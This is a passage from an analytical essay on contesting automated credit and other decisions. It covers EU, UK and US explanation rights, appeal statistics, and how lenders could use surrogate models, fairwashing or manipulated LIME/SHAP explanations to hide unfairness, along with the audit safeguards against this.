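The GDPR contains very little detail about how the review should work. Lyons and colleagues report that official guidance refers to an internal review by the operator but doesn't specify how to carry it out. An operator could therefore formally comply by using a reviewer who has ten minutes per case and sees only the score.

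### What the operator has to explain

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Lawyers argued for years about whether this gave people a right to an explanation of an individual decision, because the word "explanation" appears only in the non-binding preamble.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU settled the argument in favour of a right to an explanation. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that rated her a very good risk, the opposite of what it had apparently told the phone company.

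An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought that the agency should disclose at least the following:

- the data about CK that it had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's score, so that CK could check the answer.

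The CJEU didn't adopt this list. It held that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a concise and easily understood form. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because most people couldn't use either. But an operator can't avoid the duty by saying its model is too complicated to explain.

According to the court, the main purpose of the explanation is also to let people use their rights to give their side and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press summary that doesn't bind the court, says that people must be able to understand which of their data the operator used "and how they have been used". The corresponding passage of the judgment mentions only which data were used, though it would be hard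 to explain the procedure without saying how.

An operator can't refuse a request just because answering it would reveal a trade secret. It must give the information it wants to withhold to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the operator's interests against the applicant's. Austrian law had a general rule against access that would reveal a trade secret, and the court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule.

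Article 15 also gives people the right to see the personal data an operator holds about them, which the court treated as the way to check whether the data is correct. This right is probably the more useful one for our applicant, whose file contained a stranger's changes of address. She could have found the mistake by reading her file, even without an explanation of the model.

### Would a surrogate's explanation be enough?

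A surrogate is a separate model, so its reasons do not, strictly speaking, describe the procedure the lender applied. No court has ruled on this point, but the Austrian case gives some indication of how one might approach it.

The surrogate scored our applicant at 0.74 and would have approved her. If the lender sent her the surrogate's reasons, she would learn about her low credit use and her six years with one employer, which don't explain why the primary model refused her. CK was in nearly the same position, since the account she received led to a good score but the actual assessment led to a refusal. The CJEU said that if the two differed, the agency had to explain how it had obtained the actual result. So a surrogate's explanation almost certainly fails in the cases the system flags, where the surrogate and the primary model disagree.

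The second applicant's case is harder because the surrogate closely matched his score and made a large deduction for his postcode. A surrogate can reach the same score as the primary model by using a different variable. If that happened here, an explanation that named his postcode would be wrong about which of his data the lender used. The court accepts simplified explanations, but it specifically said he must be able to understand which of his data were used.

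The lender can avoid the problem by testing the surrogate's reason on the primary model, as it should before overturning the decision. If changing the postcode leads to an approval, the lender can tell the applicant so, and this explanation will describe the model that produced the refusal. The CJEU suggested something similar when it said the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

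The court has ruled out explanations that are complete but unintelligible, so a surrogate that is too large to read is inadequate even if it matches the primary model exactly. A lender needs an explanation that is both short and accurate about the primary model's decision on each applicant. High average fidelity doesn't guarantee that accuracy. If a surrogate agrees with the primary model on 94% of applications, 6% of applicants would receive reasons for a decision that the lender didn't make.

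The court suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result, but Huang and Grote's examples show that this may be useless for a challenge. For instance, a lender could truthfully tell our applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000, which is easy to understand but may have nothing to do with her complaint. The court said only that the national court "could" find such information sufficient. Since the explanation is meant to let people contest the decision, an applicant could argue that a change unrelated to her complaint doesn't meet the standard.

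Freiesleben and colleagues go further, arguing that the usual explanation methods alone don't satisfy the right to contest. In their reading, the GDPR arguably entitles people to test the model with other inputs, to submit facts the model didn't have, and to learn whether equally good models would have decided differently. The right to put one's side supports submitting new facts fairly directly, and the court's remark about varying the data gives some support to testing other inputs. The claim about other models is weaker. They base it on the operator's duty to use appropriate statistical procedures and minimise errors, but the court requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and the lender never applied the other models.

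They accept that this could be expensive and might expose proprietary information. But they argue that if an operator can't give people enough to support a challenge, perhaps it shouldn't automate the decision.

### The UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. The Act removed the general prohibition and kept strict limits mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. Our lender can therefore automate its refusals more freely in the UK than in the EU.

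A lender that makes a significant decision with no "meaningful human involvement" must still give the applicant information about it and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. A lender therefore takes a risk if it relies on a clerk who simply signs what the model produces.

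The two EU rulings came after Brexit, so they don't bind British courts, although judges may take them into account. An applicant in Manchester can cite the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment in her complaint, but the lender can reply that it isn't UK law.

### The EU AI Act and its new dates

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people another right to an explanation, even when the decision isn't fully automated. It covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those for recruitment and creditworthiness, and applies when an operator bases a decision on the system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the operator to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already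 provide this right, and it doesn't require anyone to review the decision.

The right in Article 86 of the EU AI Act appears to apply already, although its start date is hard to establish. Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general application date. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections.

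But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III. An operator could argue that until those rules apply, no system is legally high-risk, so Article 86 covers nothing. Neither reading is obviously wrong. Anyone refused a loan before December 2027 would do better to rely on the GDPR where it applies and use Article 86 as a second argument.

The postponement also covers Article 26(11), which requires operators to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists a decision about them. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* lists this among the affected duties. If a person makes the final decision with a model's help, the GDPR's notice duties for solely automated decisions may not apply either, so the applicant may never find out that a model was used.

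According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already in use before its application date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Stricter rules apply to systems for public authorities. A private lender that installs a model in 2027, before the high-risk rules start to apply in December, could therefore stay outside them as long as it doesn't significantly change the model's design.

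### Credit refusals in the US

US credit law long predates the current debate about AI and applies whether a model or a loan officer made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying only that she fell short of the required score or the lender's internal standards isn't enough.

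The official commentary on the regulation requires the reasons to relate to factors that the scoring system scored. It doesn't prescribe a method for choosing them, but it accepts picking the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed. This is simple for a scorecard that awards points for each factor. A random forest doesn't award points, so the lender needs something like SHAP or a surrogate to estimate each factor's contribution. As in Europe, a surrogate may name a factor that the primary model didn't use.

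A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It could write only "length of residence." This would be a poor explanation of the model, but our applicant has lived at one address for six years, so she might realize from it that something in her file was wrong.

If the lender used a credit bureau's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the bureau and tell her that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute any mistakes. If she disputes something, the bureau has to investigate, usually within 30 days. But neither law entitles her to have a person at the lender reconsider the refusal, so she may have to apply again after the bureau corrects her record.

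Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, lets people challenge adverse decisions about matters such as credit, employment or housing if a high-risk system was a substantial factor. The operator must tell the person the reasons for the decision, how much the system contributed, and the type and source of the data. The person can correct the data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act.

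Colorado legislators moved the law's start from February to June 2026 after failing to agree on larger changes, and in April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block it. The table describes the version the governor signed in 2024, so an applicant in Colorado should check the current text before relying on it.

| Law | Who can use it | What the operator must tell them | Must a person review the decision? |
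|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | People subject to significant, solely automated decisions | The logic and likely consequences, plus their data on request | Yes, on request |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People who consider themselves harmed by a decision based on most Annex III systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision, on request | No |
| UK GDPR, as amended in 2025 | People subject to significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | Yes, on request |
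| US credit law | People refused credit | The specific principal reasons, and any credit bureau used | No |
| Colorado AI Act, 2024 version | People who receive an adverse decision in which high-risk AI was a substantial factor | The reasons, the system's contribution, and the type and source of data | On appeal, if technically feasible |

### How often do people appeal, and how often do they win?

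Some of the best figures on appeals come from US health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for people covered by Medicare, the public programme mainly for Americans over 65, often require doctors to get approval before treating a patient. KFF, a US health policy research organisation, reported in January 2025 that insurers had fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests for approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those appealed. These figures cover denials by staff as well as by software, so they don't measure the accuracy of any model.

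The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users complain free of charge when the platform removes their content or suspends their account, and the platform may not decide these complaints by automated means alone. According to the European Commission, users have challenged about 165 million moderation decisions this way since 2024, and platforms reversed about 30% of them. Users can also take a dispute to an independent settlement body. The Commission reports that in the first half of 2025 these bodies handled over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

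The figures cover only people who appealed, so they aren't enough to conclude that Medicare insurers make far more mistakes than social media platforms.

### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

Return to the lender that refuses 10,000 people, 800 of them wrongly. Suppose that its reviewers are perfect and reverse every wrong refusal that reaches them, but no others. The reversal rate then depends entirely on who appeals:

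| | Appeals are difficult | Appeals are easy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused people who appeal | 160 (20%) | 400 (50%) |
| Rightly refused people who appeal | 92 (1%) | 1,840 (20%) |
| Total appeals | 252 | 2,240 |
| Share of appeals reversed | 63% | 18% |
| Wrong refusals left uncorrected | 640 | 400 |

The error rate is 8% in both columns. When appealing is difficult, mostly people with strong cases appeal, and the lender reverses nearly two-thirds of the decisions they challenge. When appealing is easy, many people with weak cases also appeal, so the reversal rate falls to 18%, even though the lender corrects more than twice as many mistakes. A regulator that rewarded lenders for low reversal rates could not tell those that make few errors from those that make appealing easy, and it could encourage reviewers to uphold bad decisions.

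Let $a$ be the share of refusals that people appeal, $r$ the share of those appeals that succeed, and $u$ the share of unappealed refusals that were wrong. If every successful appeal corrects an error and every failed one was rightly refused, the overall error rate is

$$e = a\,r + (1-a)\,u.$$

For the Medicare figures, $a$ is 0.117 and $r$ is 0.817, so the first term is about 0.096. We can't determine $u$, the share of unappealed denials that were wrong, from the appeals. If $u$ were 5%, the overall error rate would be about 14%, and if it were 50%, the overall error rate would be about 54%. Based on the appeals alone, the overall error rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 98%.

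Even the 10% figure is based on the assumption that a reversal means the original decision was wrong. Doctors who appeal often send records the insurer hadn't seen, so the denial may have been reasonable given what it had at the time. An insurer may also reverse a denial because a dispute would cost more than the treatment. Some failed appeals were probably justified, since reviewers make mistakes too.

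A reversal rate of 82% is still a good reason for someone with a denial to consider appealing, and for the insurer to find out why so many appealed denials are reversed. To estimate the error rate, the insurer would have to review a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

### Why people don't appeal

Some people don't appeal because they accept the decision or no longer need the loan or treatment. Others would appeal if they could, including the people described in the AI Now Institute's reports, whom US states never told about a decision. They could sue, but Lyons and colleagues note that cost, time and ignorance of their legal rights can stop them.

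Lyons and colleagues also describe a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, 230 of whom (44%) had appealed a content moderation decision. That is nearly four times the Medicare rate, but people with a grievance may be more likely both to appeal and to answer such a survey. Many of the 230 had trouble appealing. Some platforms offered no review, others didn't explain how to request one, and some users never received a reply. The survey predates the Digital Services Act, which now requires platforms in the EU to offer a complaints system.

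The two European court cases show how long a determined person may have to wait. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. CK's case began with a phone contract that cost €10 a month. She won a final judgment against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019. The company gave her nothing further, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the judgment refused to do so, and she had to go back to court. The CJEU ruled in February 2025, and the case then returned to the court in Vienna to apply the ruling.

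Most people would sensibly give up much sooner. Suppose the loan is worth £300 more to our applicant than borrowing elsewhere, and an appeal would take her five hours, which she values at £15 an hour. If she thinks she has a 10% chance of success, the appeal is worth £30 to her and costs £75. At 80%, it would be worth £240. She has no good way to know which figure is closer to her actual chance, because a published reversal rate describes people who chose to appeal, and she may not resemble them.

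Someone who works two jobs or reads English with difficulty may need much longer than five hours to appeal. If such people are also more likely to be wrongly refused, the group that suffers the most errors could file the fewest appeals. A lender that looks for errors only in appealed decisions would then miss many of those affecting this group.

Researchers know too little about what people affected by automated decisions want. The public submissions that Lyons and colleagues analysed came mostly from academics and companies, and they warn that many people's views are missing, particularly those of the vulnerable communities that algorithmic decisions often affect most. They cite Almada's proposal that operators involve a representative sample of affected people when designing a system, and provide information about a decision and a way to contest it in the same place, such as a web page.

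### What flags could change

A flag doesn't require the applicant to know her rights, have a free afternoon or suspect that anything is wrong.

Suppose that 12% of the lender's 800 wrongly refused applicants, or 96 people, appeal without prompting, which is close to the Medicare rate. The system flags 480 of the 800. If the lender writes to everyone it flags, and half of those 480 ask for a review, that makes 240 people. About 38 of the 320 unflagged people will appeal anyway, for a total of 278, nearly three times as many as before. The letters would also go to the 920 people whom the system flagged but the lender rightly refused. If half of them ask for a review too, reviewers will have 460 more cases. The 50% response rate is a guess, and a lender could measure the real one by sending letters to a random half of its flagged applicants.

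Flags miss some errors, so the lender has to tell unflagged applicants how to appeal too. It should also avoid telling people that their case was "not flagged", because they could easily take that to mean an appeal would fail.

In the EU, an applicant might be able to obtain the flag even if the lender never writes to her. The CJEU treated the credit profile that Dun & Bradstreet had generated about CK as personal data that CK could ask to see. The same reasoning seems to apply to the surrogate's score of 0.74 and the note that our applicant's refusal deserves examination, since the lender generated both about her. Her right to see them would still have to be balanced against trade secrets. If she obtained them, she would have the lender's own record that a second model would have approved her, which is strong grounds for demanding a review. This gives a cautious lender a reason not to run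 the second model, since no law requires it to create that evidence.

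## Can an operator use the surrogate to hide a fault?

A lender worried about creating evidence against itself could use a surrogate that makes its primary model look better than it is. The lender usually builds the surrogate, decides which explanation each applicant receives, and pays if a challenge succeeds. Suppose its data scientists fit 50 surrogates that each match about 94% of the primary model's decisions, and 45 of them contain a large penalty for certain postcodes. Showing an auditor one of those 45 could force the lender to reopen thousands of refusals, so it has a reason to show one of the other five. It could still truthfully report 94% fidelity, and the question of postcodes might never come up.

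Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) base their argument in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* on this conflict of interest. In a cooperative setting, such as a developer debugging her own model, the people giving and receiving an explanation both want the most revealing one. In an adversarial setting, such as a bank explaining a refusal, the customer may use the explanation against the bank, so the bank has no incentive to reveal much. The bank also knows far more about the system than the customer does, and Pi (2023) says in *Beyond XAI* that opaque models tend to make this imbalance worse.

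Our lender can use the same surrogate to find mistakes for its own reviewers and to give applicants reasons for its decisions. Everyone involved should want the surrogate to be accurate when reviewers use it, but the lender has a motive to prefer a less accurate one once it sends the surrogate's reasons to an applicant.

### A fair copy of an unfair model

*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines fairwashing as giving people the false impression that a model respects ethical values. The paper describes a hypothetical company whose customers complain of discrimination and ask how it made its decisions. The company searches for short rule lists that copy its model, scores each one on fairness and fidelity, and presents one that does well on both.

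One test used US census data and a random forest that predicted who earned more than $50,000. The forest placed men and women in the high-income class at rates that differed by 13 percentage points. The chosen rule list matched the forest's prediction for 90.8% of people, but its gap was only 5.8 points. A standard auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important feature in the forest and the least important in the rule list. The method did less well on criminal records from Florida. It cut the gap between racial groups from 17 points to 8, but the rule list matched the forest only 74.8% of the time, which ought to make an auditor suspicious.

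They also produced explanations for individual women whom the forest had placed in the low-income class. At the strongest fairness setting, they found a rule list for each woman that gave her the same result as the forest and treated men and women with similar records equally. This was an easy test because each rule list had to match the forest only on that woman's own case. A rule that placed everyone with a similar record in the low-income class would have passed. An applicant therefore has little reason to trust an explanation just because it reproduces her refusal.

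A small example shows how high overall fidelity can hide a fault. Our lender tests a surrogate on 1,000 applications, 800 from an ethnic majority and 200 from a minority:

| | Majority (800) | Minority (200) |
|---|---|---|
| Primary model approves | 680 (85%) | 120 (60%) |
| Surrogate approves | 680 (85%) | 170 (85%) |
| The two models agree | 790 (99%) | 150 (75%) |

The models agree on 940 of the 1,000 applications, so the overall fidelity is 94%. The primary model has a gap of 25 points between the groups and the surrogate has none. Of the 80 minority applicants whom the primary model refused, the surrogate would have refused only 30.

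There is a limit to how much a surrogate can hide in this way. Each disagreement changes one person's decision, so a group's approval rate can't move by more than the share of its members about whom the models disagree. If $\Delta_P$ and $\Delta_S$ are the gaps in approval rates under the primary model and the surrogate, and $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the disagreement rates within the two groups, then

$$|\Delta_P - \Delta_S| \leq d_A + d_B.$$

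If the surrogate agrees with the decision system on 98% of cases in each group, an operator can use it to hide at most four percentage points of the gap between the groups. If the operator reports only that the two agree on 94% of cases overall, all 60 disagreements could be among the 200 minority applicants, and the operator could hide 30 points of the gap.

This surrogate would be awkward for the lender to use for flagging. The simplest rule would flag the 50 minority applicants whom only the surrogate would approve and, if the ten disagreements over majority applicants split evenly, five majority applicants. The list would be 91% minority applicants, and the lender's reviewers would presumably ask why. A lender that wanted to mislead people would need one surrogate for explanations and another for flags, or would have to stop recording the flags. Requiring the same surrogate for both jobs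 would burden an honest lender very little.

### A model that behaves differently when someone explains it

The lender could also leave the explanation method alone and change the primary model. LIME and SHAP both test a model on altered files, many of which don't look like any real applicant's. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that decided real cases entirely by race or gender but used a harmless feature when a file looked artificial. The explanation then described the harmless behaviour.

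| Dataset | Real basis for the decision | LIME misled | SHAP misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (6,172 defendants) | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime (1,994 US communities) | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit (1,000 loan applicants) | Gender | 91% | 85% |

The percentages are the share of test cases in which the explanation no longer ranked the real basis first. SHAP was harder to mislead when the harmless behaviour depended on two features; the deception then succeeded in 67% and 71% of cases on the first two datasets. The models built to mislead LIME made the same decisions on real cases as the openly discriminatory originals, but those built to mislead SHAP matched the originals in only 75% to 91% of cases.

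Models built to hide a fault from LIME didn't hide it from SHAP, so an operator needs to know which method an auditor will use. But changing LIME's settings didn't help the auditor.

These models were extreme, and anyone with a list of real decisions could have caught them. A lender that decides only by gender approves everyone of one gender and nobody of the other, regardless of LIME's output. A global surrogate fitted to real applications would also reproduce the pattern, because the deception has no purpose unless the model discriminates on real applications. Adding made-up applications to the surrogate's training data, for instance to improve fidelity near the threshold, removes some of that protection, so a lender that does this should check the surrogate separately on real ones.

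Both papers show what an operator could do. Neither reports a company that did it.

### True explanations that leave out the reason

A lender can also mislead people without building anything. The second applicant would have got his loan without the penalty for his postcode. Suppose he would also have got it if he had used 15 percentage points less of his available credit. The lender can tell him only about his credit use. That explanation is true and gives him decent advice for next time, but it gives him no reason to complain because it leaves out the postcode penalty.

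Huang and Grote use Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's (2025) term "explanation hacking" for the risk that decision-makers select explanations to serve their own interests instead of the decision subject's. They warn that without a defined procedure for choosing explanations, contestability could become an empty promise.

An operator can usually choose from many explanations of the same decision. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person in the German credit data when the model was a typical black box. Explanation methods can give different results even when nobody is manipulating them, as the earlier comparison of LIME and SHAP showed, and Bordt and colleagues point out that this lets an operator choose between explanations while appearing to act legitimately. They list four things the operator can vary: the method, its settings, the primary model,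 and the people with whom the method compares the applicant.

The choice of comparison group is easy to overlook. SHAP measures contributions relative to an average score, and the lender chooses whose average to use. It could defend comparing a woman with all its applicants or only with other women. In the first case, SHAP can show that her gender lowered her score. In the second, SHAP gives gender a contribution of zero because everyone in the comparison has the same gender.

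Changing the primary model can have a similar effect. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each. In the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for a logistic regression. A lender could pick whichever model produced the more convenient explanations, and an examiner would struggle to argue that the other was better.

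Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so nobody can show that the operator gave the wrong one. This seems right for rankings of important features but too strong for other statements. For example, anyone who can run the primary model can check whether it would have approved the applicant if his postcode were different. The operator can still choose which true statements of this kind to volunteer, but it has much less choice if the applicant can ask.

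### Can an outsider detect it?

*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) concluded that a drop in fidelity on new people would expose only a fraction of misleading surrogates. An auditor might expect such a drop because the operator fitted the surrogate to the people who complained. The 2019 fairwashing paper found a slight drop, which gave some hope of detection, but in the 2021 tests on four datasets, fidelity usually fell very little. The misleading logistic regressions had less than half the unfairness of the models they copied, yet their fidelity remained above 92% on census data, 96% on bank marketing data, 90% on credit card data and 81% on COMPAS. The credit card result is weak evidence because the models copied there had unfairness gaps of at most four points.

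They suggest measuring the opportunity for deception instead. An auditor sets a minimum fidelity and searches for the least unfair surrogate that meets it. If surrogates with 94% agreement can have gaps anywhere from zero to 25 points, a surrogate with no gap isn't evidence that the primary model has none. The search doesn't show whether the operator cheated. It also requires the primary model's decisions, and an auditor who has those could measure the gap in them directly.

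Recent work offers some better tests. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated Slack and colleagues' deception and scored the resulting explanations with AXE, a quality measure. It reports that correct explanations always scored better on average than manipulated ones. This is encouraging, but the deception was already known, and a difference between averages doesn't show that AXE would detect manipulation in the single explanation an applicant receives.

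*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) cites studies in which people with several counterfactuals to choose from could often avoid mentioning a sensitive feature. Applicants can't detect this from one letter, but they might by comparing many. Suppose a tenth of the possible counterfactuals for applicants in certain areas mention postcode, and the lender claims to choose among them at random. If that claim is true, the probability that none of 50 refused applicants' letters mentions postcode is about 0.5%. This test requires the lender to have stated how it chooses explanations. Otherwise, it can account for the missing postcode by saying that it always gives the change that seems easiest to make.

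Some auditors may prefer to ignore the explanations and examine the decisions, as Bordt and colleagues recommend, but an operator can interfere with that too. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes earlier work in which a hand-picked sample of decisions looked fair while staying close to the full data in other respects. Auditors should therefore draw the sample themselves. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proposes that the auditor also hold a private set of cases with known outcomes, in case the operator changes its model's answers during the audit. If our lender starts approving weak applicants from one group to even out approval rates, it will probably approve some people who the auditor knows defaulted. The paper derives limits on how much unfairness an operator can hide from such an auditor, but they hold only if the operator doesn't know which cases the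 auditor has.

### Reporting fidelity by group and near the threshold

The simplest safeguard is to publish fidelity separately for each group. In the example above, the lender would have to report 75% for minority applicants and 99% for the majority, which would prompt questions about the difference. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* notes that large differences can suggest fairwashing, but that any imperfect surrogate will show some difference between groups. It also reports that fairwashing can't be eliminated completely.

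The lender should also report fidelity by group among applicants close to 0.70, where a surrogate can change decisions with the least loss of overall fidelity. Suppose the 50 minority applicants in the example all scored between 0.65 and 0.70. A surrogate that scored each of them 0.05 higher would approve them all. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, this would lower R-squared by only about 0.003.

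The difficulty is finding enough applicants to measure agreement precisely. If only 20 minority applicants are near the threshold and the models agree on 15 of them, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way. With 400 such applicants and the same rate of agreement, it falls to about four.

Like any fidelity score, these reports don't show whether a surrogate gives the right reasons. They also miss any group nobody thought to measure, such as older women from one minority. A few percentages reveal almost nothing about how the model works, so trade secrets are a poor excuse for refusing to publish them. Privacy is a bigger concern, because the lender has to know each applicant's ethnicity, which many people would reasonably hesitate to give to a company deciding whether to lend to them.

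### Letting an outsider build the surrogate

An outside party that can query the primary model doesn't have to trust the lender's choice of surrogate. It can fit several surrogates and look for reasons missing from the lender's explanations. Bordt and colleagues say that the operator's explanations become useless once an examiner has query access. They accept that the examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, but think it matters that the examiner designs them.

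Building an accurate surrogate without access to the model's internals seems manageable. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, the auditor built close-fitting surrogates from queries alone, and access to the internal weights of two neural networks barely improved the fit (an R-squared of 0.951 with access and 0.947 without). But nobody in that study was trying to deceive the auditor.

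A dishonest lender could connect the auditor to a different model from the one it uses on customers. To check, the auditor can collect decision letters from real applicants, submit those applicants' files to the model, and see whether its answers match the letters. Real files also give some protection against a model that behaves differently on artificial ones. The auditor could still miss a fault that affects very few people. If the lender pays for the audit and can choose a different auditor next year, part of the original conflict of interest also returns.

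The lender can keep its code and training data private under this arrangement. But it can't fully protect the model, because a surrogate that reproduces almost every score is a usable copy. The auditor would need to be bound by a duty of confidentiality, and would have to protect the applicants' files as carefully as the lender does.

### Fixing the models before a dispute

Aïvodji and colleagues imagine a company that fits its surrogate after people complain, to suit the people complaining. A lender can rule this out by committing to one surrogate in advance. It could give a regulator a cryptographic hash of the primary model and the surrogate, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. In a later dispute, the lender provides the files and the regulator checks that they give the same code. The commitment should include the explanation method, its settings and its reference group,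 and allow only one of each. Otherwise the lender could register 50 surrogates and choose one later.

This prevents a lender from replacing a model when somebody complains, but the lender could still register a misleading surrogate on the first day. The misleading surrogates in the 2021 study worked nearly as well on people whose data hadn't been used to build them. Updating the primary model won't necessarily expose the surrogate either. One that Aïvodji and colleagues fitted to a neural network matched it 95% of the time, and matched three other kinds of model 93% to 95% of the time. The safeguard is still worth having, because without it an auditor can't tell whether the model under examination is the one that refused the applicant.

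A hash reveals nothing about the model or the applicants, so there is little risk to secrecy or privacy until a dispute begins. The regulator then needs the actual files, which the lender needs to have kept.

### Letting applicants run their own tests

If the second applicant can change his postcode and rerun the primary model, he can discover the penalty even if the lender's explanation mentions only his credit use. Huang and Grote propose allowing a limited number of such tests, partly as a defence against explanation hacking. The applicant should first submit his own file unchanged, because something is wrong if the system doesn't return the refusal he received.

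But he has to suspect his postcode first, and he will learn little from his tests about how the lender treats other people. Huang and Grote suggest adding a summary of the features a model uses most to its model card, a short document describing the model's performance. This would give applicants some idea of where to look, but the lender would normally write the card and could leave out the postcode there too.

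Plain decisions probably expose less private information than detailed explanations. Pi cites research in which privacy attacks succeeded more often when the attacker had explanations as well as predictions, though this depended on the explanation method. The lender could therefore answer each test with only a score or a decision.

Even with a limit on tests per person, applicants can learn more by pooling their results. If 1,000 applicants each run ten tests, together they have 10,000 answers, which may be enough for a consumer group to build its own surrogate. A competitor could do the same by recruiting applicants, so the lender has a legitimate reason to require a real application before anyone can run tests, and to watch for large numbers of coordinated tests.

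## When should the explainable model make the decision itself?

A lender can mislead rejected applicants with a surrogate because the surrogate didn't make the decision. The lender could avoid this problem by using a readable model to make the decisions. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known advocate of this approach. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that organisations should build readable models for decisions that can seriously harm people, instead of building opaque ones and explaining them afterwards.

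### Rudin's argument

Rudin writes that explanations of an opaque model "must be wrong". If a surrogate reproduced the primary model exactly and people could read it, the lender could discard the primary model and use the surrogate. A surrogate that the lender still needs to run alongside the primary model is therefore sometimes wrong about it, and an applicant can't tell whether her explanation is one of the wrong ones.

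The second applicant's surrogate deducted 0.40 from his log-odds because of his postcode. That deduction was only a guess about the primary model, so the lender had to rerun the primary model with other postcodes before anyone could rely on it. If an additive model had made the decision, the deduction would have been part of the sum that led to his refusal. He wouldn't have to prove that his postcode counted, and the lender couldn't reply with a different explanation, so they could argue directly about whether a postcode should count. The lender would also have little trouble explaining the procedure it "actually applied", as the CJEU requires.

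A readable model also makes it easier to account for facts outside the data. Rudin's example is COMPAS, which leaves out how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but she suspects that many don't know it is missing. An additive model, unlike a random forest, has a figure for how much each factor changed the score. If our applicant really had moved twice because her employer relocated her, a reviewer could look up how much the moves had lowered her score and decide whether to ignore them.

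Simple models tend to need less data, so there are fewer entries to get wrong. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of files with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 3% of files with three entries.

Rudin's main example of a replacement uses only age, sex and number of previous offences. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of these is true:

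- He is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences.
- The person has more than three previous offences.

The CORELS algorithm found this list, whose error rates were similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. That comparison isn't very demanding, because COMPAS is a questionnaire designed by experts, and Rudin notes that no standard machine learning method produced it.

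Readability makes the list easy to challenge but doesn't make it fair. A 19-year-old man with no criminal record can see that it predicts his arrest from his age and sex, and he has an obvious objection to being judged that way. But no fact about his conduct would change the prediction.

The credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in 2018 that is more relevant to our lender. Entrants had to build a black-box model that predicted credit defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well on this data, and an additive model she worked on won one of the prizes.

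Her explanation for results like this relies on the Rashomon set. If many different models fit the data about equally well, some of them are probably simple enough to read. Having many such models also allows two good ones to disagree about our applicant, so a lender that finds a lot of predictive multiplicity has some reason to expect a readable model to work. That doesn't guarantee one will, so the lender still has to try building one, and *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that most people who use machine learning never do.

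Rudin adds that comparisons on fixed datasets understate the value of readability. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. The team made much larger gains by reading the models, then finding and correcting problems in the records. In our lender's case, somebody reading a model that penalised changes of address might have asked where the addresses came from before 240 people were refused.

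### How much accuracy does a readable model lose?

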